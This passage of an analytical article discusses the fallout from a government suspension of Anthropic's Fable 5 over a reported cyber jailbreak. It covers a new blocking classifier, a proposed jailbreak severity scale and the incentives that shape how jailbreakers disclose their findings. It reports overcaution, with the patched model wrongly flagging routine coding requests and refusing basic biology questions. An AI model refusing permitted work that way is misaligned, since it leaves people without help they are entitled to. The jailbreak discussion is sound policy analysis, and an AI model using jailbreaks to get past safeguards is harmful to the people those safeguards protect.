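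The company then trained the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to the less capable Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 notifies the user when this happens. Anthropic says that CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick named Anthropic's promise to look for and address security risks as one of the reasons, according to a DW report on a letter seen by Reuters. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, almost 19 days after the suspension. That period included negotiations as well as engineering, so it can't be used to estimate the time to patch.

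Anthropic said the new classifier would wrongly flag more requests during routine coding and debugging, but published no figure. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had found the model too restrictive even before the change. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the model's return, some users complained that it was refusing basic biology questions. Anthropic later adjusted the biology classifier so that it blocked far fewer harmless requests than at launch.

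Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed, and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defenders. The first prediction looks too pessimistic, since the classifier blocks nearly all attempts that use the reported technique. The second was partly right, because people who write secure software routinely ask models to repair code, and a filter that looks for hidden attacks in such requests will flag some of them by mistake.

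In the model by Arora, Telang and Xu, a software maker normally repairs flaws too slowly because it bears only part of the harm. The suspension also reversed this incentive. Anthropic lost all use of its two newest models over a finding that, according to its own tests, gave attackers almost nothing new. A company in that position has good reason to accept many wrongly blocked requests to get its product back, so faster repairs under this kind of pressure may also be cruder.

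### A scale for severity

Part of the dispute arose because the two sides had no agreed way to describe how bad the jailbreak was. In early July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
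| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can already do the same | Expert-level results with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
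| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public |

The sum of the four scores gives one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops there and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

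*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the CJS scale. A public prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while getting a model to produce a harmless textbook example of a database attack is rated CJS-0.

Another of Anthropic's examples uses Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging component that a huge number of programs contained. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Suppose that, just before then, someone had jailbroken a model and got it to find the flaw. The capability gain would be high, because no other tool could have found it. If the jailbreak found only that flaw, it would score zero for breadth, and the sum might be fairly low. An assessor could still raise the level, because the rules specifically allow this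 for a new, critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.

Now suppose someone uses the same kind of jailbreak today, and the model finds Log4Shell again. The model has done the same thing as before, but every security scanner already detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

CVSS, the usual scale for rating software flaws, gives Log4Shell its maximum base score of 10, and that score doesn't fall as scanners improve. The CJS scale rates what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, so a jailbreak can become less severe as those tools improve, even if nobody fixes it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that two decades of scoring software flaws offer lessons for scoring jailbreaks.

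The Amazon jailbreak would score CJS-0 on Anthropic's evidence, because every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic therefore has an obvious interest in this scoring method, as do the other companies helping to draft it. The rule about existing tools is still sensible, but the score depends on who chooses the comparison models and runs the tests. If companies did this for their own products, governments would have little reason to trust the scores.

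The discoverability axis could also affect how people report jailbreaks. A technique gets a full score once it is public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. That accurately reflects the immediate risk, but Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond. A researcher who reports privately could then get a slower response than one who posts the same jailbreak online, which would reward public disclosure, the behaviour companies want to discourage.

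CNAS proposes that government agencies do the scoring. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each attack, test it on models across the industry and decide what to make public. The proposal's four axes overlap with Anthropic's, but unlike Anthropic's draft, it has a separate axis for whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a whole conversation or a long task by an agent. This matters because a jailbreak that fails after one answer is much less useful for running an attack.

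### What decided who published

On 24 July, Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but withheld it, a departure from Pliny's usual practice. In August 2025, OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models with a $500,000 challenge for people who found new risks. Pliny posted a jailbreak publicly instead of submitting it, according to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025). OpenAI could not patch those models after release, but Pliny had also published openly in June 2026, when the target was a hosted model that Anthropic could fix.

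Status explains the earlier choices better than money does, because Pliny passed up a chance at a large prize and a public jailbreak brings attention that a private one doesn't. But announcing a jailbreak without releasing the prompt can also bring attention, and outsiders can't test the claim. In June, Anthropic could look through Pliny's screenshots and dispute them one by one, which would be much harder with a jailbreak it hadn't seen.

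The suspension gave jailbreakers a new reason for caution. Before June, the worst likely result of posting a jailbreak was a banned account or some misuse by strangers. Afterwards, a convincing post might also lead to every user losing access to the model. A jailbreaker who wants people to have more freedom to use models might well hesitate to risk that. Fear of another suspension fits the timing of Pliny's decision, but so does concern about misuse, and the order of events can't show which mattered.

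Other people with Fable 5 jailbreaks had different incentives. The bounty programme 0DIN pays researchers according to the severity and impact of what they report. Hall used its 11 working jailbreaks to advertise the programme, so the public learned that they existed and 0DIN got credit for finding them. Amazon's researchers reported to neither a bounty programme nor the public, and their work had a far greater effect than any other.

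Exploit brokers pay people to keep exploits secret, while release groups gain status only by publishing, and neither resembles someone who announces a break but withholds it. Legal pressure can remove an exploit that is already public. Chawake (2026), in *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline*, reports that a judge ordered a researcher to take down an iPhone exploit after a lawsuit accused the researcher of stealing trade secrets.

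Bounties, status and fear of bans probably all influence what people publish, but the Fable 5 case can't show how much each one matters, because it involves one company, one government and a few unusually visible people. It also can't show whether the suspension made other jailbreakers more secretive, because those who stayed quiet can't be counted. Testing that would require records from several companies of private reports and public posts, from well before June 2026 to well after it.

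*Policy Pulse* points out that a few weeks later, Washington lifted its restrictions on access to GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI released the model to the public, even though AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in it. On either proposed scale, a universal jailbreak should normally rate as more serious than the one Amazon found. But AISI found these during planned testing, and the government had required a preview before the wider release. Officials therefore had time to consider the results, whereas they learned about the Fable 5 jailbreak when the model was already in public use. The timing and route of a report may have affected the government's response more than the severity of the jailbreak did.
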